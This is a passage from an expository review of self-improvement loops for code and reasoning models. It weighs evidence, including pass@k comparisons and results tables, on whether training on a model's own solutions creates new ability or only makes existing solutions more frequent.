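With 2,100 programs, the loop scored 2.1 points higher than the control, with a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 4.6. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment did not show that the recursion itself helps. It did not rule out a useful effect either, since the interval's upper end is more than half of the loop's total gain of 8.4 points. The control gained 6.3 points, three quarters as much, using programs from the original model. The loop also used 57 percent more training steps in total, which could account for some of its lead.

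The last iteration added twice as many programs as the second but gained only 2.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the second. Even the final models mispredicted about half of their own new programs, so the loop still had programs to learn from.

An earlier exam had made the loop look much better. It consisted of 889 programs that the original model had failed to predict. Under the final test conditions, the original model got 12 of them right, and after one iteration the four copies got 92 to 131 right. On the new exam, the first iteration added only 0.4 points. An exam built from a model's failures favors almost any changed version of that model, because the original's score is already so low that a change can hardly reduce it.

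The source of the answers may explain why iterations helped so much more in Wilf and colleagues' test. Their solver can learn from a specification only after solving it, so a better solver produces new training examples. Schröder's interpreter supplies the answer to every program, including those the model never predicts correctly. The OEIS loop is closer to Wilf and colleagues' solver for the targets it tries to solve, although it also gets some answers from relabelling.

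### New ability or more frequent old solutions

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may only be more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the base model (the model before training) many more attempts.

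Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula from the model of stalling. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 50 percent of its attempts and another in 1 percent, and training changes these rates to 95 percent and zero.

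| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| pass@5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| pass@256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it with five attempts and nearly always solves both problems with 256. In this example, training made one solution more frequent and eliminated the other.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In their own training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

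A base model might reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. A check of its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems in one set. Luck is less of a concern for programs, which must pass every test. The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but narrow the range of problems it can solve. They make an exception for distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's reasoning, because a distilled model stayed ahead of its base throughout. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

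*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum. The loops above are also relevant to the dispute, although none repeats Yue and colleagues' test exactly. Wilf and colleagues report success with one and ten attempts on three sets of specifications, each time testing the loop on the same set it trained on.

| Specifications | Attempts | Prompting only | Loop without new specifications | Loop with new specifications |
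|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated set | 1 | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| | 10 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 80.1% |
| MBPP | 1 | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| | 10 | 24.6% | 22.6% | 53.7% |
| HumanEval | 1 | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |
| | 10 | 18.0% | 14.8% | 25.2% |

On the translated set, the loop without new specifications raised the success rate at one attempt but not at ten, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Inventing specifications raised both rates on all three sets. But ten attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking the trained one with more attempts, since base models often catch up only after dozens.

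SOAR used far more attempts. Without retraining, its 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. After training on its own programs, the model solved 19.9 percent of the test puzzles, up from 14.3 percent. This gain is harder to reconcile with the narrow view, but SOAR chooses answers by vote, so making an existing solution more frequent can also turn a failure into a success.

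The long run by Bailey and colleagues is the strongest 2026 evidence for new ability. Their system solved more problems than repeated sampling from the original model. It also solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning alone never solved. Those problems were chosen because reinforcement learning had failed on them, so that figure has the same bias as Schröder's first exam. The system had also generated 8 million outputs by then, compared with 4 million for reinforcement learning. Its total counts every problem solved at any point in the run, whereas Yue and colleagues test a single trained model.

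In Formal Disco, the trained model proved 25.5 percent of a set of lemmas with one attempt per lemma, while its base model proved 20.7 percent with 32 attempts per lemma. But the first training examples came from Claude, so the improvement could be the distillation effect that Yue and colleagues describe.

Schröder's result suggests the opposite. The loop doubled the model's accuracy to 16.7 percent when it answered directly, but the original model could already get at least 47.3 percent right by the slower method of writing out its reasoning first.

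Training a model on its own successes on a fixed set of problems seems mainly to make it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The evidence that the model gains new abilities is stronger when the loop also adds problems that lead towards the unsolved ones, but it still lacks a test that gives the base and trained models the same large number of attempts at problems neither has trained on.

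### What this means for random starts

With a random start, asking whether a solution was already in the base model is not very informative, since random search can in principle find every program. Yue and colleagues mention the same problem for language models, which would eventually produce any text by choosing words at random. Their test is informative only because base models succeed within a practical number of attempts.

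Random policies fail this practical test for longer programs. In the OEIS work, even if a billion of the roughly 10^25 programs with 25 symbols solved the same target, random sampling would need around 10^16 attempts to find one. The extended run proposed only about 3 × 10^10 programs, so a loop that finds such solutions can do far more than its starting policy could. But the improvement doesn't have to come from retraining, as LODA's growth showed.

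The finding that training can narrow a model's range is more relevant. It matches the case in the model of stalling where learning some solutions makes others less likely. Because the OEIS loop stores its solutions, the narrowing would hurt its performance on sequences it hasn't solved yet. Researchers could measure this by setting some sequences aside, saving the network after each iteration, and giving every saved version the same number of attempts at the sequences set aside.

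When a loop that starts from a pretrained model plateaus, that is weak evidence about when one that starts from a random network will stall. The pretrained model has already learned many common programming patterns from people, while the random network still has to discover them and so can improve much faster early on. For the same reason, the random network's early growth doesn't predict how much a pretrained model would gain from the same loop.

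Some systems fall between the two. *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) describes a code model that learns from solutions found by a guided search and needs no human-written code. Applying the pass@k test to such a model would show whether training narrows the range of problems it can solve even when it has no human solutions to recall.
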